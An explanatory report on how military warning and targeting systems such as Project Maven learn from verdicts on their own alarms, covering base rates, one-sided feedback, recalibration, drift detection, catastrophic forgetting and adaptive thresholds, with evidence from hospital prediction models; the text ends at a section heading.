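# Military warning and command systems that learn from their own alarms: drift, feedback loops and data poisoning

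## How a warning system learns from its alarms

A military warning system combines sensors with software that looks for threats in the sensor data, such as a missile on a radar, a drone near a base, vehicles massing in satellite imagery, or an intruder in a computer network. When an event looks dangerous enough, the software raises an alarm to call for attention or action. Programs that help commanders interpret such data date from the 1970s. Early versions ran on decision trees, which are chains of if-then rules, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses of AI. Newer ones often contain a model trained on many past examples with known answers. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match those answers.

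A trained model can change after delivery. Each of its alarms turns out right or wrong, which provides another example with a known answer. A system learns from its alarms when these outcomes are fed back into it and change how it treats later events. How far armed forces let their systems do this is largely secret. The public evidence consists of interviews, officials' statements and vendors' press releases. It shows that developers retrain models between versions, but there is much less evidence that fielded systems update themselves from each day's alarms.

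### One event from sensor to update

In this invented example, a radar watches the airspace around a base. One night it receives a string of faint echoes, and its software joins them into a track, the record of one object's position and speed over time. The object is small and flies 120 metres up on a straight course at 25 metres a second.

A model turns these measurements into a score, here an estimate of the probability that the object is hostile. The system raises an alarm if the score is above a set threshold. This track scores 0.34 and the threshold is 0.20, so the system raises an alarm.

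The right alarm threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that an object is hostile, M the loss from a missed event (a real threat for which the system raised no alarm), and F the loss from a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected loss of p × M, and raising an alarm has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. The alarm has the lower expected loss whenever p exceeds F / (F + M). A commander who considers a missed drone four times as bad as a false alarm should therefore set the threshold at 1/5, or 0.20.

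After an alarm, an operator may turn a camera on the object, jam its radio link or shoot at it, and some short-range defences can fire automatically. The verdict is the later finding that the alarm was right (a confirmed alarm) or wrong (a false alarm). For example, the camera may show that the object was a gull, or a search party may find wreckage with a warhead in it.

Someone then has to record the verdict. Roboflow, a company that sells image-recognition tools, offers a civil example. Its software lets a reviewer mark each event as correct, incorrect or inconclusive and, according to Roboflow's *Operator Feedback*, keeps the reviewer's identity with the mark. Feedback from a customer's own program has no verified reviewer and appears as "Unknown". The inconclusive option matters because a reviewer who can choose only right or wrong has to guess in doubtful cases, and the guess then looks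 the same as a verdict the reviewer was sure of.

The stored verdict becomes a label, the known answer for the original measurements. A label is useful only if it comes with those measurements as they stood when the alarm went off, the score, and the model version. Without them, developers cannot reconstruct what the model got wrong.

Updating the model with verdicts on its alarms completes the feedback loop. In batch retraining, developers collect labels for weeks or months, train a new version, test it and release it. Under online updating, the model changes continually as verdicts arrive. The two methods differ in who can intervene before a verdict affects the model in service. Vendors' language often blurs this difference, because a product can "learn from feedback" by either method. Roboflow's *Human-in-the-Loop Computer Vision* states plainly that, in the company's own product, operators'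 feedback "does not retrain the model on its own" and only guides the team that assembles the next version.

### Why most alarms are false when threats are rare

Suppose a radar network follows 100,000 tracks a day, of which 10 are hostile. The system detects 95% of the hostile tracks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.5 true alarms (0.95 × 10) and about 100 false ones (0.001 × 99,990), so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

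In general, with h for the share of events that are hostile, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are real = (d × h) / (d × h + f × (1 − h))

The same result is easier to see in odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a given track is hostile are 1 to 9,999. An alarm is 950 times as likely on a hostile track as on a harmless one (0.95 divided by 0.001), so it multiplies the odds by 950, raising them to about 1 to 10.5. The alarm is strong evidence, but the track is still probably harmless because hostile tracks are so rare.

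| Hostile tracks among 100,000 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.01% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 99 | 91% |

Perfect detection barely changes the share of alarms that are real, but cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold raises it to about half. The bottom row describes a day of mass attack. Nine alarms in ten are real that day because the traffic has changed, while the software is the same as in the top row. An operator who had learned over a quiet year to expect false alarms would be badly wrong.

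Because real threats are rare, most of the new examples a system collects from its alarms are harmless things that resemble threats. Over 90 days, the radar network in the example would collect about 855 confirmed alarms and 9,000 false ones. It would also miss 45 hostile tracks, which nobody would ever label unless they did visible damage. This is called one-sided feedback, in which a system receives verdicts only on events that raised an alarm.

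Satellite imagery has a related difficulty. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, speaking as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that analyses imagery and maps, told The Cipher Brief that the object his analysts want fills about 0.02 percent of the view, and that its owners are often hiding it. His figure measures area, not frequency, but the effect is similar because nearly everything a model examines is background.

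### Four things an update can change

The radar's scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the events scored at 20% prove real. If they were calibrated, at least 20% of alarms above a threshold of 0.20 would prove real. Only 9% do, so the scores overstate the danger. The developers have several remedies, which differ in how much of the system they change.

They can move the threshold, which is a single number. Raising it from 0.20 to 0.40 might cut false alarms from 100 a day to 40 while detection falls from 95% to 80%. The operators would then see 48 alarms a day, 8 of them real, and would miss two hostile tracks a day instead of one every two days. The model itself would not have improved. Some products let users make this kind of change themselves. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a data-fusion platform from the software company Palantir,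 which by the company's account notifies operators when events satisfy rules that users have defined. An operator who edits such a rule changes which events raise alarms, but no learning is involved.

Recalibration corrects the probabilities a model assigns to events without changing how it ranks them. If tracks scored near 0.34 have proved hostile one time in ten, a correction curve can map 0.34 to 0.10. The commander can then resume weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed attack, which requires accurate probabilities. But recalibration can't separate gulls from drones if the model gives them the same score.

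To make the model score gulls and drones differently, the developers have to change its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns measurements into a score. A modern image-recognition network has millions of them. Retraining on the labelled gulls might make the model respond to the flutter that a flapping wing causes in a radar echo. This is the most powerful kind of update and the hardest to check, because new weights can change the score of every event, including kinds of event absent from the recent alarms.

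Language-model assistants can also change when the documents and data they consult change. A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, reads and writes text. Software around it can fetch stored material and give it to the model with the user's question, so that the answers change while the model's weights stay the same. The Maven Smart System, the main US platform for finding and managing targets, has tools of this type. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, draws on unpublished Palantir documentation to describe one tool that analyses documents uploaded by users, another for building assistants with an organisation's own information, and a policy library for decisions on sharing intelligence with allies. If an analyst uploads a note that a certain site produces false alarms in fog, the assistant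 may treat that site differently the same afternoon, without any retraining.

Errors in reference data also have to be corrected separately from the model. During the 2026 war with Iran, an American cruise missile probably hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls, according to a preliminary Pentagon inquiry summarised by the Bulgarian news site Money.bg in *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* ("Anthropic's artificial intelligence directed the strikes on over 6,000 targets"). People familiar with the findings attributed the strike to outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images show that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. The preliminary account does not establish that Maven or any other model produced the error. If the cause was an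 outdated record, retraining an object detector would not have corrected that record.

### Where armed forces use them

Crews in air and missile defence watch tracks much like those in the example. Counter-drone units do the same at shorter range and with more clutter. In September 2026 the US company Anduril and the drone maker ORIGIN agreed to explore linking ORIGIN's interceptor to Lattice, Anduril's software, which merges radar and other sensor data into one picture. In their announcement on the trade site Soldier Systems (2026), the companies promise joint tests and shared data but do not mention learning from past engagements. There seems to be no detailed public account of an air or missile defence system whose model changes in response to its own alarms.

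Imagery analysis is better documented. Besides its targeting work, NGA runs ASPEN, a programme to automate analysis for warning. Whitworth described warning as the search for departures from the baseline of past activity. A system that works this way needs a new baseline whenever normal activity changes, so it needs some updating even if no one reports whether its alarms were correct.

Command decision support covers a wider and vaguer range of software. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) list tasks that officials and companies have proposed for it, from choosing artillery targets to early warning of preparations for war. They caution that models tend to fail in settings that differ from their training, which is the main reason for wanting to update them. They also acknowledge that they lack exact information about how the systems work. Even Park,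 Shim and Kim (2026), two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its weapons research agency, write in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that the maturity of AI planning systems is hard to assess because the details are not public.

### Maven and retraining by the developer

The best public evidence on how these systems are updated comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System grew out of that project, with Palantir as the main software contractor. According to CSIS, an alarm begins when computer-vision models find and label a possible target in live video, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Analysts review the label. A user can then compare aircraft or other weapons within reach, order a strike and watch its effects through the same sensors.

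In Project Maven's early years, operators adapted before the models did. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book on the project, describes the first deployment in Somalia. The algorithms judged each video frame separately, so detections flickered on and off, and they picked up everything. Analysts soon stopped using them. The project then sent a specialist in drone video to work alongside the analysts. The specialist coaxed them back and adjusted how they used the tool, including whether a detection should appear as an outline or as a blob that could hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. Confidence grew after an algorithm spotted a person in the bushes whom no analyst had seen, though Manson calls the system "extremely shonky for years after that".

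The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps made retraining regular. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, comes closest of any public account to describing the whole loop. It draws on her interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and reports a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and production, timed to coincide with military exercises. Company engineers sat beside soldiers and collected complaints, and a contractor, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous testing. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved its performance across different conditions. This was a clear case of drift, a change in events or their meaning that makes a model less accurate, and people led the repair.

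Probasco found that operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had slipped. This protects the unit, but an algorithm that is off raises no alarms, so it collects no verdicts that anyone could use to improve it.

How an analyst's individual correction reaches the model is less clear. The platform records two kinds of verdict: the analyst's check of the label before a strike and the damage assessment afterwards, which Probasco says the system can store. An assessment that a truck was destroyed confirms that the weapon hit, and perhaps that the object was a truck, but not that the truck belonged to the enemy. The most direct official statement on how corrections return to the model is a list of aims in NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The document reports that NGA's part of Maven has generated millions of data labels, and it sets objectives of improving the conversion of analysts'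 structured observations into labels and "increasing analyst feedback to models". Since the agency wants to increase this feedback, some presumably reaches the models already. The statement does not specify how many corrections enter training, who settles disagreements or how long a correction takes to affect a released model.

*Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), describes a strike in Syria during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but whether that detection is recorded as a correct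 warning of a threat depends on whose account is accepted.

Pentagon officials told a conference in September 2026 that Maven's users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000, and that the system had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, as Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said of the algorithms that "we're pushing them out", and that the operational community then reconstructs the process to improve things. This fits a cycle in which developers release algorithms and users respond. Stanley was describing changes to a way of working at least as much as changes to a model, and in these remarks he did not mention automatic learning.

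Independent measures of accuracy are scarce. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports older tests in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven did worse outside the desert terrain that dominated its training data. During the Iran war the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), former officials have since said that the war's AI systems largely worked as programmed, but that the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up. Manson, who has a similar worry, told GZERO Media (2026) that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day, and that the ability to cross-check them is eroding. If she is right, alarms are accumulating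 faster than people can carefully judge them.

### Learning in the field

Claims of continual learning come mostly from companies. In September 2026 the Finnish firm NestAI announced a partnership with Saab, the Swedish arms maker, to add adaptive software to Saab's electronic warfare sensors. The release on Soldier Systems describes a system that "continuously learns from operational data and adapts to changing conditions". In the same release, Saab's chief digital officer speaks more cautiously of "exploring how to lay the foundations" for such systems. Neither statement gives test results or makes clear whether the sensors would update themselves or receive new versions from the developer.

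The network-defence company MixMode makes a stronger claim about a product closer to use. Its software watches network traffic, continuously updates a model of expected behaviour and flags whatever does not fit. In August 2026 the company announced that the Pentagon had certified the platform for certain military systems and that a US intelligence agency had authorised it for its own systems. If the company's description is accurate, defence networks may now run a model that keeps updating while in use. However, the model learns from the traffic itself, and the announcement does not mention verdicts on past alarms. The Pentagon certification covers software security and risk, not whether the model becomes more accurate as it changes.

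One of the US Army's aims is for models to learn in the field. Two divisions are trying out a prototype network called Next Generation Command and Control. One has trained models to scan sensor data and nominate targets, and a commander decides whether to fire. Joe Welch, the official in charge of buying such systems, said in December 2025 that the Army wants model developers and soldiers to be able to "fine-tune models at the edge", which means adjusting the weights close to the fighting. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025), the Army press article that reports his statement, also quotes a project manager who said that storage and computing power are almost unlimited at headquarters but much more limited at the front.

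Even away from the front line, computing power limits how often anyone can retrain a model on classified data. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told the September conference that the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres for this training and is asking Congress to pay for its own secure data centres.

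## Recalibrating a model from alarm outcomes

Recalibration needs far less computing power than retraining because the usual method adjusts only two numbers, which a laptop near the front could do. Verdicts on whether alarms were correct are harder to get, and developers have to decide how many to use and how soon to act on them. No armed force appears to have published figures on recalibrating a warning model. Most of the available figures come from hospitals, which use models to score each patient's risk of a complication and usually learn within weeks who had it. The rest come from simulations and proofs.

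### How a model goes out of date

Drift can start in the inputs, when a model processes events unlike those in its training data, as happened with imagery models in Ukraine. In 2023 Mark Munsell, NGA's director of data and innovation, said the agency had not typically trained its models to recognise destroyed equipment. Albon reported for the defence news site C4ISRNET that the war made wrecks relevant and NGA began training its models to recognise them. A model trained without examples of wrecks has to assign a burnt-out tank to one of its existing categories, and the nearest may be "tank".

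Threats can also become more or less common while looking the same as before. The US Veterans Health Administration runs a national algorithm that flags patients at high risk of hospital admission or death. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, which covers 2016 to 2021, reports that a smaller share of its flags proved right when those outcomes became rarer. Moving a model to a new setting can have the same effect. In February 2021 Vanderbilt University's hospital in Nashville extended its suicide-risk model to a much broader range of patients. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) report in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that the median number of flagged patients for each true case rose from 19 to 136, although it stayed near 22 among the original kind of patient. An air-defence unit that moves its software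 from a quiet border post to a busy port should expect a similar rise in alarms for each real threat.

A change in what a signature means is harder to repair. The radar in the earlier example gives high scores to small objects that fly low, slow and straight. If nearby farmers buy crop-spraying drones, tracks like these will more often come from farmers' drones. Wrecks have this effect too, since a tank-shaped outline beside a road may be a working tank in the first week of a war and a wreck six months later.

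Several of these changes usually happen together. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven modelling methods on veterans' hospital records. The models overstated risks as event rates fell. In the kidney-injury models, the methods' performance diverged when the link between patients' characteristics and their outcomes changed.

### Correcting the scores with two numbers

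The standard correction is logistic recalibration, which *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* credits to the statistician David Cox in 1958. It works on log-odds. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. The method replaces each score p with a corrected score p′:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

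Developers choose a and b so that the corrected scores fit past verdicts as closely as possible. Changing a moves every score up or down, and changing b spreads the scores out or draws them together.

Suppose that alarms scored at 20% are right only 5% of the time. The logit of 0.20 is −1.386 and the logit of 0.05 is −2.944. With b = 1, the shift a is their difference, about −1.56, and it applies to every score. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, so its corrected logit is −1.56, or a probability of about 17%. The track that scored 34% in the earlier example drops to about 10%. A commander who wants an alarm whenever the probability of a hostile object exceeds 20% should now set the threshold at a raw score of about 54%, and that track would no longer raise an alarm.

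A shift with b = 1 is exactly right if the model was calibrated before and only the frequency of threats has changed. If hostile tracks become rarer but the evidence is equally strong, all the odds shrink by the same factor, and a is the logarithm of that factor. A shift of −1.56 multiplies the odds by about 0.21, as if hostile tracks were nearly five times rarer than in the training data. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, describes this one-number correction as the method to use when developers suspect a different outcome rate.

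The same arithmetic shows why a correction learned in peacetime is dangerous at the start of a war. If the number of hostile tracks rises from 10 to 1,000 in 100,000, the odds that a track is hostile rise 101-fold. The track with a corrected score of 10% would then have a 92% chance of being hostile, assuming nothing else had changed. The peacetime correction would still give it 10% until enough new verdicts arrived. A commander with intelligence of an imminent attack could raise *a* by hand without waiting for those verdicts, because here *a* reflects only how common threats are.

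The slope b corrects scores that are too extreme or too moderate. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, scores of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. According to *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models*, a fitted slope below 1 means that the original model's coefficients are larger than the new data warrant. Estimating b well requires verdicts on both high-scoring and low-scoring events, but a system with one-sided feedback has few or no verdicts on low-scoring ones.

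As long as b is positive, the correction keeps events in the same order. More flexible curves can fit more complicated errors, but *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* warns that they may also fit noise. It argues that a curve that reorders events produces a different model and should not count as recalibration.

### What drift did to hospital models

A model often still ranks cases well after its risk estimates have drifted. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on the following nine years. The models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start. A patient who developed acute kidney injury received a higher risk score than one who did not about 75% of the time, according to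 *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Meanwhile, the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, and the models increasingly overstated the risk. The overstatement stayed small in the random forest and the neural network but grew in the regression models.

Drift was larger in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. The same review covers its predictions for 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of that period, 4.1% of patients died and the average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. If every patient had the average risk, the shift needed to correct the scores would have grown from about −0.3 to about −1.05. A single correction made in 2001 would therefore have been less than a third of the size required ten years later.

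### How many verdicts to use

Every recalibration relies on a count of confirmed alarms, which varies by chance. If 5% of the alarms in a group are hostile, 100 verdicts will contain 5 confirmed alarms on average, but 3 or 8 would not be unusual. The standard error, which measures how far the observed rate typically falls from the true one, is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100), or about 2.2 percentage points. With 1,000 verdicts, it is 0.7 points.

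The correction magnifies even an error of two points. About 18% of the time, a batch of 100 verdicts will contain two or fewer confirmed alarms, or nine or more. If these are the alarms scored at 20%, two confirmations give a shift of −2.51 and nine give −0.93. For the commander who wants alarms above a true probability of 20%, the raw score needed for an alarm would be 75% after the batch with two confirmations and 39% after the batch with nine, even though the threats and the model were the same and every verdict was correct.

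A longer window of verdicts gives a steadier estimate but responds more slowly to change. If the true rate jumps from 5% to 30%, a 100-verdict window gives an estimate of about 30% after 100 more verdicts. A 1,000-verdict window gives about 7.5%, because it still holds 900 old verdicts.

Updating a model is worthwhile when the drift is larger than the noise in the estimate. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updated models ended up worse calibrated than a model left alone when the event rate was constant, but the unchanged model's calibration got worse at every check when the rate rose or fell. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration did better than other ways of updating and was the least sensitive to the length of the window.

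*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a compromise used for a set of COVID-19 survival models. The developers used a window of 2,000 patients that moved forward 500 at a time, and they updated only when the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage points. All the updating methods they tried reduced that gap by about 10 percentage points compared with no updating, and all ranked patients about equally well. Shifting *a* alone worked almost as well as fitting both numbers.

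Developers can also do without a fixed window by designing the correction to change slowly. In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) start from the existing correction and treat it as a belief with a stated uncertainty. Each new outcome shifts the belief a little, and by less as evidence accumulates. A variant allows for occasional changes in the world, so it keeps adjusting more readily. For any sequence of data, they prove limits on how much worse the updated model can do on average than the original, and on how far it can fall short of the best corrections chosen in hindsight. More aggressive updating tends to widen the first gap and narrow the second. In their main tests, they set the method so that updating could add no more than 5% to the original model's average loss. The limits loosen in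 proportion to the number of quantities adjusted, so they are useful for a correction with two numbers but would mean little for a network with millions of weights.

Their hospital test used 108,002 admissions in San Francisco between 2012 and 2020, of which 2,756 led to a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They trained the original model on the first 2,500 admissions, then ran the methods on the later ones in chronological order. The ranking figure in the table is the probability that a patient with the disease receives a higher score than one without it. The calibration figure is an index whose ideal value is zero.

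| What happened to the original model | Ranking | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.904 | 1.526 |
| Recalibrated after each batch of outcomes | 0.906 | 0.693 |
| Recalibrated, allowing for changes in the world | 0.907 | 0.450 |
| Replaced by a model retrained on all past data | 0.924 | 0.657 |
| Combined with the retrained model, and recalibrated | 0.924 | 0.429 |

Recalibration removed more than half of the calibration error and left the ranking almost unchanged. Only retraining improved the ranking, and the improvement was modest, with slightly overlapping confidence intervals. The hospital also had an easier task than a warning system, because about 2.6% of its patients had the disease, roughly 250 times the rate of hostile tracks in the radar example.

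A correction that works well on average can work badly for some groups. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, 20% of patients belonged to a group whose risks shifted differently from everyone else's. A single correction for all patients left that minority with a calibration error of 0.590, compared with 0.176 for the majority. Letting the correction differ by group narrowed the gap, with errors of 0.498 for the minority and 0.233 for the majority. Similarly, a single correction based on a radar's mostly inland traffic would work less well for its few sea-skimming tracks.

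*Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives a method that brings the average calibration error to at most ε while adding no more than ε² to the squared error of the original predictions. In the worst case, the method needs a number of outcomes proportional to 1/ε³, and the paper proves that no method can improve on that rate. The best earlier method needed a number proportional to 1/ε⁴. At the new rate, halving the calibration error takes eight times as many outcomes. If the constant of proportionality were 1, reaching an error of 5 percentage points would take 8,000 outcomes, or 73 days of alarms from the radar network. Reaching 1 percentage point would take a million, or 25 years. Ordinary data should require fewer outcomes than the worst case, but an adversary has reasons to make the data harder to learn from.

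### Deciding when to update

Many hospitals recalibrate their prediction models on a fixed schedule, which Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) calls inefficient and sometimes detrimental. Vanderbilt's alternative is a drift detector, a program that compares predictions with outcomes as they come in and signals that the model needs updating when the two diverge. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) describes the detector.

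The detector adjusts a calibration curve slightly after each outcome and uses it to estimate how far each prediction was off. It keeps a list of recent errors and tries splitting the list at different points into older and newer errors. If the newer errors are larger on average than the older ones, by more than chance would explain, it reports drift and discards the older ones. The remaining outcomes mostly date from after the change, so developers can fit the new correction to them. The list grows until the detector finds drift, then shrinks.

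If 5% of 900 older alarms and 12% of 100 newer ones were confirmed, a detector would probably respond. The gap of 7 points is about three times the standard error of the difference, which is about 2.3 points when nothing has changed. If 8% of the newer alarms were confirmed, the gap would be only 3 points, and the detector would need more verdicts before responding.

A detector that checks repeatedly will eventually find a large gap by chance, so it needs a stricter standard of proof than a single test. Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026) measured a related effect in *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*. They took a common method for producing intervals meant to contain 90% of future values, and recomputed the interval as simulated streams of 100,000 points arrived. At its worst moment in each stream, the interval contained 83.8% of future values on average. Their own method, designed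 to remain valid whenever the analyst stops, reached 89.0%. Its proof assumes that the data do not drift, so it addresses repeated checking but not drift.

After an alert, someone still has to decide how much to change the model. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a test that compares possible updates and accounts for how few cases each is based on. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, then ran the detector and the test together on records of 1.74 million operations at veterans' hospitals. They trained three models on 2013 data and followed them from 2014 to 2023. At each alert, the test could keep the model as it was, shift a, fit both a and b, or fit a flexible curve. Over the ten years, the procedure recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four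 times and the readmission model six times, whereas a quarterly schedule would have changed each model 40 times.

The detector monitored calibration for all patients together. After an update, gaps in accuracy between men and women, and between Black and White patients, sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened. A warning model could likewise pass an overall calibration check while losing accuracy on one kind of threat.

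A detector also can't be used to determine why the numbers changed. In another of Vanderbilt's models, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions seemed to decline in the last year of monitoring. Davis and colleagues point out that care could have improved or the model could have become miscalibrated. Similarly, confirmed alarms around an air base may fall because the enemy is sending fewer drones or because it has switched to drones that the model scores too low.

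### Forgetting old threats

Retraining the weights, unlike adjusting two numbers, can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an ability it learned earlier. The same weights help to score every kind of event, and training moves each weight in whatever direction reduces the errors on the current examples. If those examples contain no cruise missiles, nothing in the training counteracts a change that ruins the network's ability to detect them.

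Suppose every confirmed alarm in the radar network's last 90 days was a small drone, and the last cruise missile came two years ago. A model updated on this record could become more accurate on recent targets but lose the ability to recognize cruise missiles, even though every verdict in the record was correct. Its daily results would show only the improvement. Developers can mix stored examples of older threats into each round of training and test every new version on those threats before release. Both precautions depend on the old examples still resembling what the sensors would record today.

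Keeping the old model in service also limits the damage. Feng and colleagues simulated a model that was retrained first on the latest 75 cases and then, abruptly, on only the latest 30. Their method combined the retrained model's scores with those of the original. The combination deteriorated when the retrained model did, then recovered as the method shifted weight away from the retrained model. When the data changed once, early in the test, the combination's ranking figure averaged 0.658 over the whole run, compared with 0.624 for the original model alone and 0.689 for a combination that used a model retrained on all the data.

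According to the paper, the guarantee covers average performance, and an updated model may do worse than the original for a time. A hospital treats patients every day, so good months can offset a bad week, but an air-defence network might face its only serious attack during a bad week.

### Setting the threshold by counting errors

Recalibration tries to make the probabilities right. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, instead adjusts a threshold according to how often the system errs. It builds on conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible answers in place of a single one and aims for a chosen error rate α, the share of cases in which the truth falls outside the set. For a radar track, the set could contain "hostile", "harmless" or both, and the system could raise an alarm whenever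 "hostile" is in it. Standard conformal prediction assumes that past and future events are interchangeable, which is not true under drift. The adaptive version therefore replaces the fixed α with a working level α(t) and changes it after every event:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the truth fell outside the set and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A lower working level produces larger sets, and so more alarms. With a target α of 0.10 and a γ of 0.005, each error lowers the level by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one error, so the level holds steady only when one event in ten is an error.

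The long-run error rate is guaranteed for any sequence of events, even one that an enemy has chosen. The proof is short. If the working level falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so no error can occur and the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, every event is an error, and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since it moves by γ times the difference between α and err(t), those differences can't add up to a large total either. After T events from a starting level α(1), this gives:

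|observed error rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γ × T)

Starting from 0.10 with the same γ, the observed error rate after 10,000 events must be within 1.8 points of the 10% target.

A warning system's error rate depends heavily on which events are counted. If every track counts, a system that never raises an alarm is wrong about only 10 tracks in 100,000, so meeting a 10% error target across all tracks does almost nothing to limit missed attacks. To limit them, the rule would have to count only hostile tracks, and at ten a day it would take almost three years to collect the first 10,000.

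An average can also hide long bad stretches. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the standard one because it holds only on average over the stream. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, point out that a method can satisfy it without using the data at all. For example, a program could list every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answer the tenth time. Liang, Ren and Chen instead add up how far the method is from its target at each moment. Their algorithm uses drift detection to decide which past data to keep for calibration, and they prove that it comes close to the lowest possible total under both sudden and gradual drift. The proof requires events to be independent of one another, a condition that an enemy who adapts to the system's responses would violate.

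Gibbs and Candès tested their rule on stock prices and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. A fixed method fell well short of its 90% target whenever the count moved to a new zone, while the adaptive one stayed close to the target. A larger γ makes the rule respond faster but makes the threshold swing more.

The rule works only if someone learns err(t) after each event. Suppose a hostile drone passes without an alarm, nobody finds out, and the software records the silence as a success. The working level then rises by 0.0005 when it should have fallen by 0.0045. The sets shrink, and the next drone is slightly less likely to raise an alarm. Gibbs and Candès restrict their method to cases where the true outcome becomes known every time, and leave outcomes that arrive late or in large batches as open problems.

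## Alarms and silences without a reliable verdict

Like the adaptive threshold rule, any system that learns from its alarms can go wrong when a threat passes unnoticed. People investigate alarms but seldom silences, so a missed event is either left out of the record or recorded as harmless. Some verdicts on alarms also arrive late, and others merely repeat what the machine suggested. Mathematicians have worked out much of the theory. Most of the experiments come from hospitals, laboratories and air traffic control, and the military evidence here comes from accident inquiries.

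### How a silence becomes a harmless label

Suppose a radar signature appears 1,000 times in a season, and 300 of the objects are hostile. The system raises an alarm on this signature as long as its estimated risk is above 20%. Crews have time to check 600 of the alarms, chosen at random, and find 180 hostile objects. The database records the other 400 as harmless because nobody reported anything wrong. The database now shows 180 hostile objects in 1,000, so the updated estimate is 18%.

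When the estimate is 18%, the alarms and checks stop. The next 1,000 appearances are all recorded as harmless, which lowers the estimate to 9%. After ten seasons it is 1.8%, although 300 hostile objects have passed each season. The daily statistics would look excellent throughout, with no false alarms and no known misses.

Counting only the checked cases gives 180 out of 600, the correct 30%, and the alarms continue. This repair takes almost no work. The database needs an entry for unresolved cases, like the "inconclusive" option in Roboflow's software, and the learning algorithm has to skip those cases.

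Skipping them does not help a system whose first estimate is too low, because that error can last indefinitely. If the first estimate for this signature had been 15%, no alarm would have sounded, no verdict would have arrived, and the estimate would have stayed at 15%. Overestimates of danger tend to get corrected, because they set off alarms that are then checked. With a first estimate of 60%, those checks would have lowered it to about 30% within a season.

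### The apple-tasting problem

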